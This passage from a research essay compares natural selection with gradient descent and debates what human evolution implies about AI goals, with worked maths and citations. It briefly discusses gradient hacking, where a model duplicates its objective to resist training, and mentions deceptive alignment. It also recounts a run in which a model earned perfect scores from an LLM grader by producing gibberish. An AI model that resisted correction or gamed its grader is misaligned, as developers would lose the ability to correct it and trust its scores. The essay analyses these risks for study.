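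Sourbut replied that competition between organisms can be a kind of sampling. If fitness is an average over many possible environments, each generation meets only a few of them, which could produce correlated noise like that of SGD. Sourbut accepted that the proof had not shown this, but considered the shape of the noise a minor detail. Sourbut added that practical optimizers such as Adam already change the step size in many ways, and doubted that the differences between SGD, momentum methods and Adam affect the conclusions people want to draw from the analogy. Nostalgebraist answered that engineers keep inventing optimizers because the differences matter, and that Adam and SGD find solutions with different characteristics.

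Sourbut's result is enough for conclusions that concern only which small changes tend to survive. But nostalgebraist is right that the details matter for inductive bias. Suppose SGD has trained the two-weight network from the previous section to u = 1 and v = 3, where it stops. Mutation with a finite β would keep changing the weights, which would wander along the curve uv = 3 to pairs such as (1.5, 2). All these pairs give the same outputs, but in a large network such wandering can lead to a solution that behaves differently on new inputs.

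### When mutations are not small

The researcher Leo Gao gives an example in which mutation and gradient descent behave very differently. A network has two identical modules and a component that compares their outputs. The network works normally if the outputs match and produces garbage if they differ. Gradient descent can change both modules at once, but a random mutation will almost never change both in the same way, so selection removes nearly every mutant in which either has changed.

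A loss with two weights, a and b, one for each module, shows how:

L = ((a + b)/2)² + 1000(a − b)²

The first term is the task loss, which falls as the weights approach zero, and the second penalizes any difference between a and b. At a = b = 1 the loss is 1. The penalty is at its minimum there, so its slope is zero and the total loss has a slope of 1 in each weight. Gradient descent therefore lowers both weights equally, and the penalty stays at zero. A mutation that lowers a by 0.1 and leaves b unchanged raises the loss to about 10.9.

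This is compatible with the derivation by Whitelam and colleagues, because the difference depends on the size of the mutation. If a mutation lowers only a by 0.0001, the loss falls to 0.99991, because the penalty grows with the square of the mismatch while the improvement grows in proportion to the change. Small enough mutations can therefore alter the modules one at a time. The example also needs a penalty that grows smoothly from zero, because a loss that jumped at the slightest mismatch would have no gradient where the modules match.

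Gao's example is relevant to gradient hacking, the idea that a model might arrange its internals so that training cannot change its objective. A model that stored its mesa-objective twice and checked that the copies matched could be well protected against large random mutations, but it would not be protected against gradient descent.

Large mutations can also change which traits selection favours. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) describes experiments with self-copying computer programs in which high mutation rates favoured programs that tolerated mutations over those with the highest fitness. Robustness loses this advantage when mutations are small enough, because they do little harm to any variant.

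### Keeping the best of many mutants

Another way to approximate the gradient is to try many mutations and keep the best. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic studied such algorithms, using a model from population genetics in which each mutation spreads through the population according to its own effect on fitness before another arises. They proved that as the number of mutants tried at each step goes to infinity and the steps become small, the best mutant converges to the SGD update for the same batch of data. This avoids part of nostalgebraist's objection, because both methods are then subject to the same noise from the batch.

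This requires an enormous number of mutants when a network has many weights. The chance that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of the gradient is 1 in 6 for a network with two weights, about 1 in 3,500 with ten, and about 1 in 10³¹ with a hundred. Kucharavy and colleagues accept that coming this close is unrealistic above a hundred dimensions.

Even so, they trained a network of 9,854 weights to recognize handwritten digits with only 20 mutants per step, and it passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps, compared with about 10% for guessing. They explain that a mutation can help without lying close to the gradient. In an untrained network, about half of all random directions reduced the loss. SGD's own updates also vary widely in direction. With batches of four images, the most common angle between two updates was about 80 degrees. Selection can therefore train a network of this size, but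 the result does not show that it produces the same network as SGD.

Kucharavy and colleagues also argue against combining several successful mutations into one update, because they point in almost unrelated directions. This is a weak reason, since nearly all random directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Successful mutations still share a small component along the gradient, which survives averaging while the rest tends to cancel. Evolution strategies, which researchers have since applied to language models, rely on this shared component.

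### The Price equation

Biologists have their own reasons for thinking that selection follows a gradient. The Price equation describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, it gives

change in average = variance of the trait × slope of relative fitness against the trait

Suppose a population is split equally among trait values of 0, 1 and 2, with relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In the next generation the three groups make up 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the population, so the average trait value rises from 1 to 4/3. This change of 1/3 equals the trait's original variance, 2/3, times the slope of relative fitness against trait value, 1/2. The slope corresponds to the gradient and the variance to the learning rate.

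Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this to a general form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the traits or weights, f is the slope of performance, M rescales the movement in each direction, b covers other systematic changes, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the matrix of variances and covariances of the traits. In gradient descent, it is just the learning rate. Newton's method computes M from the curvature of the loss, while Adam computes it from the sizes of past gradients and adds momentum through b.

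Frank presents the equation as a way of dividing change into parts, "not an empirical hypothesis". This makes it useful for comparing algorithms. But because b and ξ can take any value, the equation can describe any change, so the shared form can't be evidence that two algorithms produce similar results.

Grimmer's *Direct From Darwin* sets conditions that an optimizer can fail. It considers a population that reproduces asexually, with mutations of variance μ² in each direction and fitness that does not depend on the other organisms. For a group whose genomes vary only a little, the average genome moves by

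variance × gradient of the logarithm of fitness

and mutation adds μ² to the variance in every generation. The descendants of a single individual therefore evolve faster at first. Their average does not move in the first generation, because there is no variation to select from. It moves by μ² times the gradient in the second and 2μ² times the gradient in the third.

To keep the group's variance small, Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of the group at each generation. This choice adds noise, whose variance must equal μ² minus any increase in the variance of the group being followed. The group's variance is the learning rate, so a falling learning rate requires extra noise, and the rate can never rise by more than μ² per generation. SGD with noise that obeys this rule faithfully simulates an evolving lineage. Ordinary SGD's noise comes from its batches of data and need not obey the rule.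 Adam doesn't fit either, because its momentum keeps the weights moving when the gradient is zero, which selection cannot do. Grimmer has to alter the momentum term to make Adam fit.

A simulated lineage is also only part of a population. Grimmer imagines a maze in which every corridor has the same fitness, the walls are lethal, and a region of higher fitness lies beyond the exit. The gradient is zero in the middle of a corridor, so gradient descent without noise would stay where it started. A population spreads along the corridors by mutation until some of its members reach the exit, and their descendants take over. A single lineage can also get out, but only by random drift.

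### What the same update rule would imply about the product

None of these results proves that, under ordinary training conditions, mutation and SGD have the same chance of reaching any given final set of weights when they start from the same weights and use the same loss and data. If that were proved, networks trained by the two methods would have the same properties equally often, including whatever goals they had, and experiments on one method would apply to the other.

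Even a proof that gradient descent and natural selection are mathematically the same would not let us predict a language model's properties from an animal's. SGD can train an image classifier or a chess player, depending on the network, the objective and the data. Natural selection differs from language model training in all three. People also disagree about whether a model's weights correspond to a genome or to a brain. Sourbut treats natural selection as a reasonable starting point when nothing better is available, but expects specific evidence about neural networks to outweigh it easily.

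If gradient descent and natural selection favour the same small changes on average, both will have difficulty producing a mechanism that helps only once it is mostly built, such as the search algorithms that Hubinger and colleagues discuss. Noise and large mutations can sometimes overcome this difficulty, so it need not be equally severe for both.

People also often cite evolution to show that selecting for a result need not produce something that wants that result. This inference does not require the two processes to be equivalent. Mutation and gradient descent both allow such a mismatch, whatever the step size or noise, because the loss depends only on what a network does, not why it does it. But that does not make a mismatch likely in either case.

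The derivation for infinite β also bears on whether a model inherits its optimizer's method of search. Natural selection tries random changes and discards the bad ones, while gradient descent calculates slopes. In the limit of very small mutations, both follow the same path through weight space and arrive at the same network, so the way that network solves problems can't depend on which procedure trained it.

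## Whether training is more like evolution or like a person's learning

Even if gradient descent and natural selection follow the same slope, we still have to decide which part of a language model corresponds to which part of an animal. CuriousApe11 (2023) raised this problem in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture and its way of learning. Programmers choose both for a neural network, and gradient descent is the way of learning they chose, so it looks more like the brain's learning rule than like natural selection. One commenter preferred to compare gradient descent with the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight for longer when there is more food around and otherwise tumbles at random. That movement also approximates gradient descent, but nobody would use it to predict a language model's goals.

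Evolution shaped the human mind over billions of years, and learning shapes it over one lifetime. Three processes shape what a language model does: programmers design the network and its training, gradient descent sets the weights, and in-context learning adapts the model to its input. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman compares evolution to gradient descent and a person's learning to in-context learning. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, instead compares evolution to the programmers' design work and a person's learning to gradient descent. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same comparison as Byrnes in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026.

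| | Evolution | The genome | Learning in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman | Gradient descent | The weights | In-context learning |
| Byrnes | The programmers' work | The training code | Training |
| Alexander | AI companies' design work | The learning algorithms they write | Next-token training |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that the parts of the analogy match exactly. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that pretraining and RL lie somewhere between evolution and a person's on-the-spot learning. He placed in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

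### Levels of optimization

In his essay, Alexander responds to the claim that a language model is "just a next-token predictor". He argues that the phrase describes the process that shaped the model, and that a similar phrase would describe people.

Evolution optimized the human genome for survival and reproduction. The genome could not hold everything a person needs to know, such as the vocabulary of their native language or their mother's face, so evolution supplied algorithms for learning from experience. Alexander thinks the most powerful of these is predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and changes its connections to predict better. Predicting what a tiger will do requires knowing something about tigers, such as that they pounce, so a brain that learns to predict builds a model of the world. Someone doing arithmetic relies on what this process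 built, but isn't thinking about reproduction or their next sensation.

AI companies similarly could not write down everything a model needs, so they wrote learning algorithms, and models learned most of what they needed through next-token prediction. In Alexander's account, a model is a next-token predictor only at the level where a person is a predictor of sensations. The calculations it actually performs may be ordinary arithmetic.

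His evidence is a study by Anthropic of how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains. A separate internal feature for every possible count would take 100 dimensions for a 100-character line, while a single quantity that grew with the count would be too imprecise. Claude instead represents the counts along a helix in six dimensions, and compares the current count with the line's width by rotating these curves. The training loss only measures whether the model predicted the line break, so nobody could have inferred this method from it.

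The evolutionary half of the argument is enough to support Alexander's main conclusion, since reproduction was the criterion that shaped our brains and most of our thoughts plainly aren't about it. He admits that this version mixes levels, because reproduction corresponds to the companies' profits and next-token prediction to predictive coding. His further claim that people are predictors too requires predictive coding to be true, and the essay relies on a Wikipedia definition for that. The argument also doesn't settle how much a model's calculations resemble human thought. The closest human parallel Alexander found to the helix was a description of brain cells that track location, whose activity apparently has the shape of a torus.

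### Who designs the learning algorithm

Byrnes was arguing against a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The forecast was that people would build it in the way evolution built the brain, and Byrnes divided this into three claims:

1. An outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, searches for an inner one.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people do not understand what it has found.
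3. The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without the outer one running.

Byrnes expected at least one of these to be false, because people would write the learning algorithm themselves. Automated search is good at producing programs that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run but work on a few simple principles, and people had invented every well-known one.

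Language models have since come closer to fitting all three claims. Gradient descent finds the weights, people struggle to interpret them, and the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions. In an update to the essay, Byrnes conceded that one could call GPT-3 a learning algorithm discovered by automated search, but doubted that its kind of learning would be enough for AGI. By 2026 Amodei thought models were very good at learning and adapting within a long input.

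Byrnes's pairing and Buckman's both describe something real, because people still write the learning algorithm that trains these models, and that algorithm finds a second one. To choose between the pairings, we have to look at what each process is like.

### Phases and forgetting

Buckman starts with differences between networks and people that researchers often treat as defects in networks. One is that a network has separate phases for training and use, while a person learns and acts at the same time. If we compare training to evolution, this difference disappears, because human intelligence also has two phases, a slow one that produces the genome and a fast one within a lifetime.

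Another is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on a new skill suddenly loses an old one, whereas a person who takes up the piano does not forget how to drive. The one-weight network from earlier, which outputs w times x, shows how this happens. After it learns to output 6 for an input of 2, w is 3. If it then trains only on a new example, in which an input of 1 should give 5, w moves to 5 and the network outputs 10 for an input of 2. A large network has enough weights to fit both examples, but the loss on the new example does not penalize changes to the old answer. Something similar happens in evolution, where a population can lose a trait it no longer needs, as cave fish have lost their eyes.

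So training looks more like evolution on both features. But Buckman chose the pairing because it fits these facts, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

The other half of Buckman's pairing fits less well, because in-context learning doesn't change the weights. Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, discussed this with Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025). He compares a model's context, the text it currently has as input, to a person's working memory. During sleep, a person also seems to transfer some of the day's experience into the brain's connections, whereas a model starts its next conversation with the same weights.

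Byrnes describes a similar difference on a shorter timescale. Someone working on a hard problem may understand part of it in the first few minutes and build on that in the next few. Byrnes thinks the brain does this by continually editing what it has learned, and that without this a person would be like an amnesiac. A model with fixed weights has to carry any new understanding in its activations and in the text it has written so far.

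### Data, genomes and weights

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words, which would take someone more than 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Networks are very inefficient learners if training corresponds to a person's learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of this data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids some mistakes that AIs make. If training corresponds to evolution instead, the data should be compared with the experience of all our ancestors, and the amount is no longer surprising.

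Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, considers other explanations for the gap. One is that people take in just as much data as networks if we count everything they see, hear and touch. Gwern replies that most of this input is repetitive, and that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Another explanation is that children learn faster because they choose what to learn from, but they also choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. Gwern adds that networks look about as efficient as people when researchers give both the same small task. The essay proposes that brains are enormous networks that learn in very large steps, though Gwern rates this explanation as unlikely.

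The size of the genome limits how much evolution can explain. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries at most 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights takes up 1.12 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight, nearly 190 times as much. Gwern gives a very loose estimate of 100 trillion for the brain's equivalent of weights, so the genome has about one bit for every 17,000 of them. That is too few to list their values, so the genome can only contain something more like instructions for growing a brain that learns.

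Buckman acknowledges that this weakens the comparison, as does the fact that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. One reader replied that engineers use densely connected layers because they suit the hardware, so the part of a model that matters may be much smaller than its weight count suggests.

Karpathy also thinks pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and builds general algorithms for learning and solving problems. He guesses that a future model could hold the algorithms in about a billion weights and look up most facts instead of storing them. At 16 bits per weight, that model would take up 2 gigabytes, less than three times the size of the genome. If he is right, pretraining produces something like what people inherit from evolution, along with a large store of knowledge that evolution could not have passed on.

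Evolution did pass on some detailed abilities. Karpathy mentions the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of being born. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of human ability is inherited in this way. In a reply to CuriousApe11, Byrnes said that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, and contrasted this with the view of Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that learning within a lifetime matters less. Byrnes thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to Pinker's side, and that this difference leads to some disagreements about AI.

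### Evolving networks that learn faster

If evolution mostly supplies a way of learning, it should be possible to breed networks that learn quickly without breeding in the knowledge itself. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tried this with small networks. Each generation went through four steps:

1. Every network started with the weights it had inherited.
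2. Gradient descent trained it briefly on a task.
3. The networks that scored best after this training became parents.
4. Their offspring inherited the parents' original weights, from before the training, with some random changes.

As in most of biology, a network could not pass on what it learned to its offspring. Learning affected evolution only by influencing which networks reproduced. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

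The first task was to balance a pole on a moving platform. After 2,000 generations the evolved networks were no better at it than untrained ones, keeping the pole up for an average of 5.3 time steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 6.9 for the untrained networks. On a second task, networks had to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. Without any evolution, gradient descent needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data. After 4,000 generations it needed 148. The networks' error on the task had stayed flat or risen during those generations, so evolution had made the task easier to learn but had not made the networks better at it.

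The evolved networks also learned in a different order. Ordinary gradient descent first separated plants from animals and only later separated birds from fish. Evolution without any training followed the same order. With the new method, the networks learned all these distinctions at the same time.

In its published assessment of the paper, the journal eLife called the evidence incomplete and said it was unclear how far the models differ from earlier ones. The networks also evolved on the same task they later learned, so the experiment does not show that they became better learners in general. They inherited a value for every weight, which a human genome is too small to encode, so the experiment does not test whether evolution could achieve the same speed-up through a genome of realistic size.

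### Information per update

Patel suggested to Karpathy that pretraining and in-context learning differ in how much a model retains from each token. Dividing the 1.12 trillion bits of Llama 3's weights by its 15 trillion training tokens gives about 0.07 bits per token. When the model runs, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate values for each token in its context, which is 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed and compared knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago.

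This compares storage space, though, and the difference in learning must be much smaller. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any of them. The model calculates all 320 kilobytes from its weights and the tokens it has read, so each new token can add at most 17 bits of new information.

In RL, the reward provides very little information. Karpathy describes a model that makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and gets the right answer in three. The update then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any mistaken steps. When 3% of attempts succeed, finding out whether one attempt succeeded provides about 0.19 bits on average, or about 0.00002 bits per token if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long. In pretraining, every token in the text corrects the model's prediction.

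Natural selection also gets little information from each trial, because a whole life affects the next generation's genes mainly through the number of surviving offspring and relatives. People learn more from each attempt. Karpathy points out that someone who has solved a problem will review which steps helped, and Sutskever notes that a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game. In this respect, the simplest form of RL is closer to evolution and pretraining is closer to a person's learning, so one analogy may not suit all of training.

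### Whether brains use gradients or predictions

Networks calculate their gradients by backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers. The earlier network that outputs u × v × x, and should output 6 when x = 2, shows why a brain might find this difficult. The slope of its loss for the weight u is

2(uvx − 6) × v × x

The right change to u therefore depends on v, a weight further along. If u and v were connections between brain cells, the change in u would have to depend on the strength of v, and it is not obvious what signal could carry that information back to u.

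Researchers have proposed learning rules that avoid this problem by using only information available at the connection itself. Donald Hebb proposed the first in 1949. His rule strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides of it are active together. According to Gwern, every such rule so far has performed worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. Gwern also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested that GPT-4 may have a much better learning algorithm than we do. But we can't infer which rule the brain uses from how well these rules perform in artificial networks. People who debate the analogy disagree even about whether the brain does something equivalent to gradient descent.

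Alexander uses predictive coding to describe the brain's objective, not its update rule. A brain could therefore learn by prediction, as a language model does, but use a different update rule with different inductive biases.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models don't predict in the sense that animals do. He accepts that prediction is one of the basic ways animals learn. But he said that an animal predicts what will happen when it acts and then finds out, while a language model learns to predict what a person would write and, in use, does not change after an unexpected reply. Sutton also said that animals never learn from examples of the correct action, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

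Patel objected that children learn a great deal by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but considered this a small addition to prediction and trial and error. Patel later argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and RL are less distinct than Sutton supposes, since predicting a token and receiving a correction is like RL with an episode one token long. He thinks the order differs, since evolution produced animals that learn from reward and can also imitate, whereas developers train a model to imitate first and then use rewards.

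Karpathy also says that model training is unlike animal learning, but his view of animals is nearly the opposite of Sutton's. He thinks people use RL mostly for motor skills such as throwing a ball, and hardly at all for solving problems. In his view, much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing as evolution prepared it to. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point that animals inherit, and he calls the resulting models ghosts because they come from imitating documents. Sutton would have developers rely much more on trial and error, while Karpathy thinks animals learn little that way. Both say that training is unlike animal learning, but we can't conclude from their agreement what training is missing.

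### Who sets the reward

Nobody decides what counts as fitness in natural selection. A person's learning depends partly on rewards that evolution built in, such as the pleasure of sweet food, which the person can't easily change. Sutskever suspects that emotions work similarly, as built-in signals of how well things are going. He recalls reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks.

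Developers choose both the training data and the reward, so some people think selective breeding is a better comparison than either natural selection or a person's learning. A dog breeder controls the conditions the dogs live in and decides which dogs reproduce. Selecting for friendliness in those conditions produces friendly dogs, and we would not call the breeding a failure just because the dogs don't try to maximize their number of descendants. By the same reasoning, we should judge a model by whether it behaves as its developers intended, rather than by whether it tries to maximize reward everywhere.

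Breeders have cruder tools than developers do. They have to wait for useful variation and can select only whole animals, while gradient descent adjusts every weight. Breeders also have no practical way to put a concept such as "what people want from a companion" into a dog's genome. A language model can learn that concept from text, although it may not act on it.

Developers also control the reward less completely than the comparison suggests, because they often have to leave the scoring to a program. Karpathy describes an RL run in which one language model graded another's solutions to maths problems. The scores suddenly became perfect, but the solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The grader's training data had contained no such text, and the grader happened to give it full marks.

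### Conclusions that depend on the comparison

The choice of comparison matters most for forecasts of a sudden jump in ability. Quintin Pope describes the reasoning behind these forecasts in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Evolution built brains that learned much faster than evolution could, and human abilities then grew very rapidly. If gradient descent is like evolution, it might also create something that improves much faster than gradient descent can improve it. But if gradient descent is like a person's learning, it is already the fast process, and human history gives us no reason to expect a faster one inside the model. In-context learning might still be a reason to expect one, but we would have to establish that by studying models.

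The comparison also affects which human example we use when asking about a model's goals. Under Buckman's pairing, we look at how what people want relates to their genetic fitness, while under Byrnes's, we look at how an adult's values relate to the rewards that shaped them.

Under any of these comparisons, it is still true that a model need not pursue the score it was trained on, as concluded earlier. Byrnes rejects evolution as an analogy for how people will build AGI, but wrote in reply to CuriousApe11 that evolution is a perfectly good example of this point.

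Slow training can produce a fast learner whether training is more like evolution or like a person's learning. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that can learn to avoid a food after one bad meal. A child may take years to learn to read, but can then learn a new fact from a single sentence.

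## What human evolution shows about goals and abilities

Until recently, human evolution was the only known example of an optimization process producing a general intelligence, so people trying to predict AI often look at it. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet hardly anyone sets out to spread their genes. Human abilities also grew slowly for hundreds of thousands of years and then very quickly. Some researchers expect AI to repeat both patterns. Others think each pattern had a cause that AI training lacks.

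### Taste buds and fitness

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread, through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. People could raise theirs by having as many surviving children as possible, but many use contraception instead. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the usual conclusion that we shouldn't expect an AI to pursue what its training optimizes for by default, because humans, our only example of an intelligence created by an optimization process, did not end up pursuing what evolution had optimized for.

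Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) explains the mismatch using taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more descendants. Over thousands of generations, this produced a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make people want more of the foods they have just enjoyed. The sensor doesn't measure fitness or whether more sugar would still help. Where chocolate is cheap, it works as it did before, and people overeat.

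John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote in 1992 that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* explains that the two descriptions predict different behaviour. If taste buds adjusted to maximize a person's fitness, people whose diet had too many calories and too few vitamins might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

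Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the idea to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay from the company Mechanize, quotes and summarizes their case. They say it would have been hard to predict that humans would come to enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow large, colourful tails, and that it will be just as hard to predict what AIs will do once they have more power. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

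The taste-bud example isn't enough to support that conclusion. It explains how a mismatch arises, but a liking for sugar is not a bizarre result of selecting people who found enough to eat. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist says that aliens who studied early humans could have predicted that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. The pessimist agrees that sensible aliens could have predicted this, but thinks the same aliens would predict that today's language models will end up caring about things we don't even have words for.

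### Whether people could have wanted fitness

Quintin Pope argues that natural selection could not make early humans want inclusive genetic fitness. Selection acts on the genome, but a person's desires form later, around things the person has learned to recognize. No early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so early humans could not differ in how much they wanted it, and selection had no such differences to act on. Pope compares this to directing a plane to a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. A language model, by contrast, learns about human values during training, so gradient descent can strengthen behaviour that uses the concept of human values.

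Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, that understanding friendliness is different from being friendly. A model can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They are right, but Pope's argument still weakens the analogy to evolution. Early humans could not have wanted fitness, while a model that understands human values might or might not come to want what people value.

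Another explanation of the mismatch is that pursuing fitness directly is too difficult. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a dragonfly's brain is too small to understand fitness and that a larger one would not suit the way a dragonfly lives. Early humans who tried to calculate what would spread their genes would often have got it wrong, so built-in desires served them better. If this explanation is right, training could favour a proxy that is easier to pursue even when the model has the concept of the intended goal, as it might with the cleaning robot that pursues dust. The difficulty is smaller for a language model, though, because it has to represent human values anyway to predict what people write.

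Both sides also appeal to the size of the genome but draw opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the genome was too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns and has less need of that shortcut, so they expect it to produce real friendliness less readily than evolution did. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that selection could shape motives only coarsely because it had to work through the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight and so ties behaviour closely to the training data. The essay compares this to upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

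Finer control over the weights makes a model's behaviour match its training more closely, but when several motives would lead to the same behaviour, inductive bias still determines which one the model learns. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. Pope sees no particular reason to expect a difference, and notes that gradient descent has a strong bias towards simplicity.

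### Ice cream and contraception as changes in training

Pope argues that every person learns from scratch, so a modern human is the result of a new training run on different data. He is objecting to the common description of the modern world as a new environment in which an old system misbehaves. When someone eats ice cream, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the person learns to seek out ice cream. Pope's lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this is hard to follow, because developers often use a learned reward function and don't know exactly what it rewards.

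Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Mowshowitz says that if Pope is right, a system's values depend heavily on the details of its data and training, and developers keep changing both as they build more capable systems. He doesn't see why this should reassure anyone. Pope replied that a system's values could hardly depend on anything else. Developers choose the data and the training conditions, so they have far more influence over the result than evolution had over each child's experiences. How much this helps depends on whether they know which details matter.

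Pope's account fits ice cream better than it fits contraception. A person has to taste ice cream to learn to want it, but people can want contraception without any new rewards, because they can work out that it lets them have sex without pregnancy. Their desire stays the same while they reason out a new way to satisfy it, and a trained model could do the same without any change to its weights.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

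The writer Kaj Sotala challenges the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness at all. He imagines someone who keeps 100 moths and wants paler ones. Each moth has two copies of a colour gene, and the population starts with 120 copies of the pale variant and 80 of the dark. The owner lets the paler-looking moths breed, and the next generation has 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark. The pale variant's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark variant's is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

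The owner was optimizing for pale moths, and the two numbers measure how strongly the owner's choices favoured them. The arithmetic would be the same if birds had eaten the darker moths. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading. It argues that fitness can measure the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

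The traits that selection favours also change, even while it keeps favouring higher fitness. Sotala describes bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote. The toxin kills competitors that have neither. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin is a waste of energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then a waste too, so selection removes that as well. When both have gone, a strain that makes the pair can invade again.

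Sotala therefore considers whether people still want the particular things that selection favoured, and concludes that they mostly do. We still want sex, and most of us want children and take care of them. People could limit their families even before modern contraception. A study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. A desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because parents also had to want to keep them alive. In a 2022 study, 22% of the people polled neither had nor wanted children, so a large majority either had children or wanted them. Sotala thinks people who choose not to have children are acting on other desires that selection favoured, and takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained consistently towards one goal would keep that goal as its abilities grew.

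Leo Gao accepted most of these facts but still thought that evolution was a reasonable analogy. Self-play also has a changing target, since a Go program may earn reward for a tactic only until its opponents learn to defend against it. Moths become darker when dark moths survive better, so survival and reproduction are closer to the real target than any colour is. Gao's argument requires only that people's old desires now have different consequences, such as fewer children, not that they have acquired new ones.

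Gao gives the eradication of smallpox as an example of how far the consequences can shift. People have always feared death and cared about others, but for nearly all of history nobody tried to eliminate a disease. When knowledge and technology improved, the same motives led to behaviour that nobody had seen before.

In response, Sotala separated two versions of the argument from evolution. In the weaker one, a behaviour can continue after it has stopped serving its original purpose, so an AI's behaviour might differ from what its developers intended by some unknown amount. In the stronger one, human history shows that it will differ so much that it becomes unrecognizable. Sotala accepts the weaker version, which Gao thinks is enough to justify the worry.

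The eradication of smallpox is an awkward example for Gao, because our ancestors would have welcomed it. It shows that behaviour can change suddenly while motives stay the same, but whether the change is welcome depends on the motives. Gao worries about deceptive alignment in AI, and we can't infer from the human case how likely a model is to start with a goal that would lead to it.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are an enormous success for evolution, measured by the number of copies of our genes. There are about 8 billion of us and at most 300,000 chimpanzees. One critic replied that selection promotes genes according to their relative frequency, and that people often knowingly pass up chances to spread theirs. Both can be right, since we can't tell from the size of a population what its members want. The count helps us judge whether a mismatch between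 evolution's objective and human goals has led to disaster so far, but not whether humans adopted that objective as a goal.

### What one case can establish about goals

Human evolution is a counterexample to the claim that a system produced by optimization always adopts the objective that shaped it. Few people in this debate believe that claim, and the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* calls it "a really dumb idea". The disagreement is about how often the objective fails to carry over under gradient descent.

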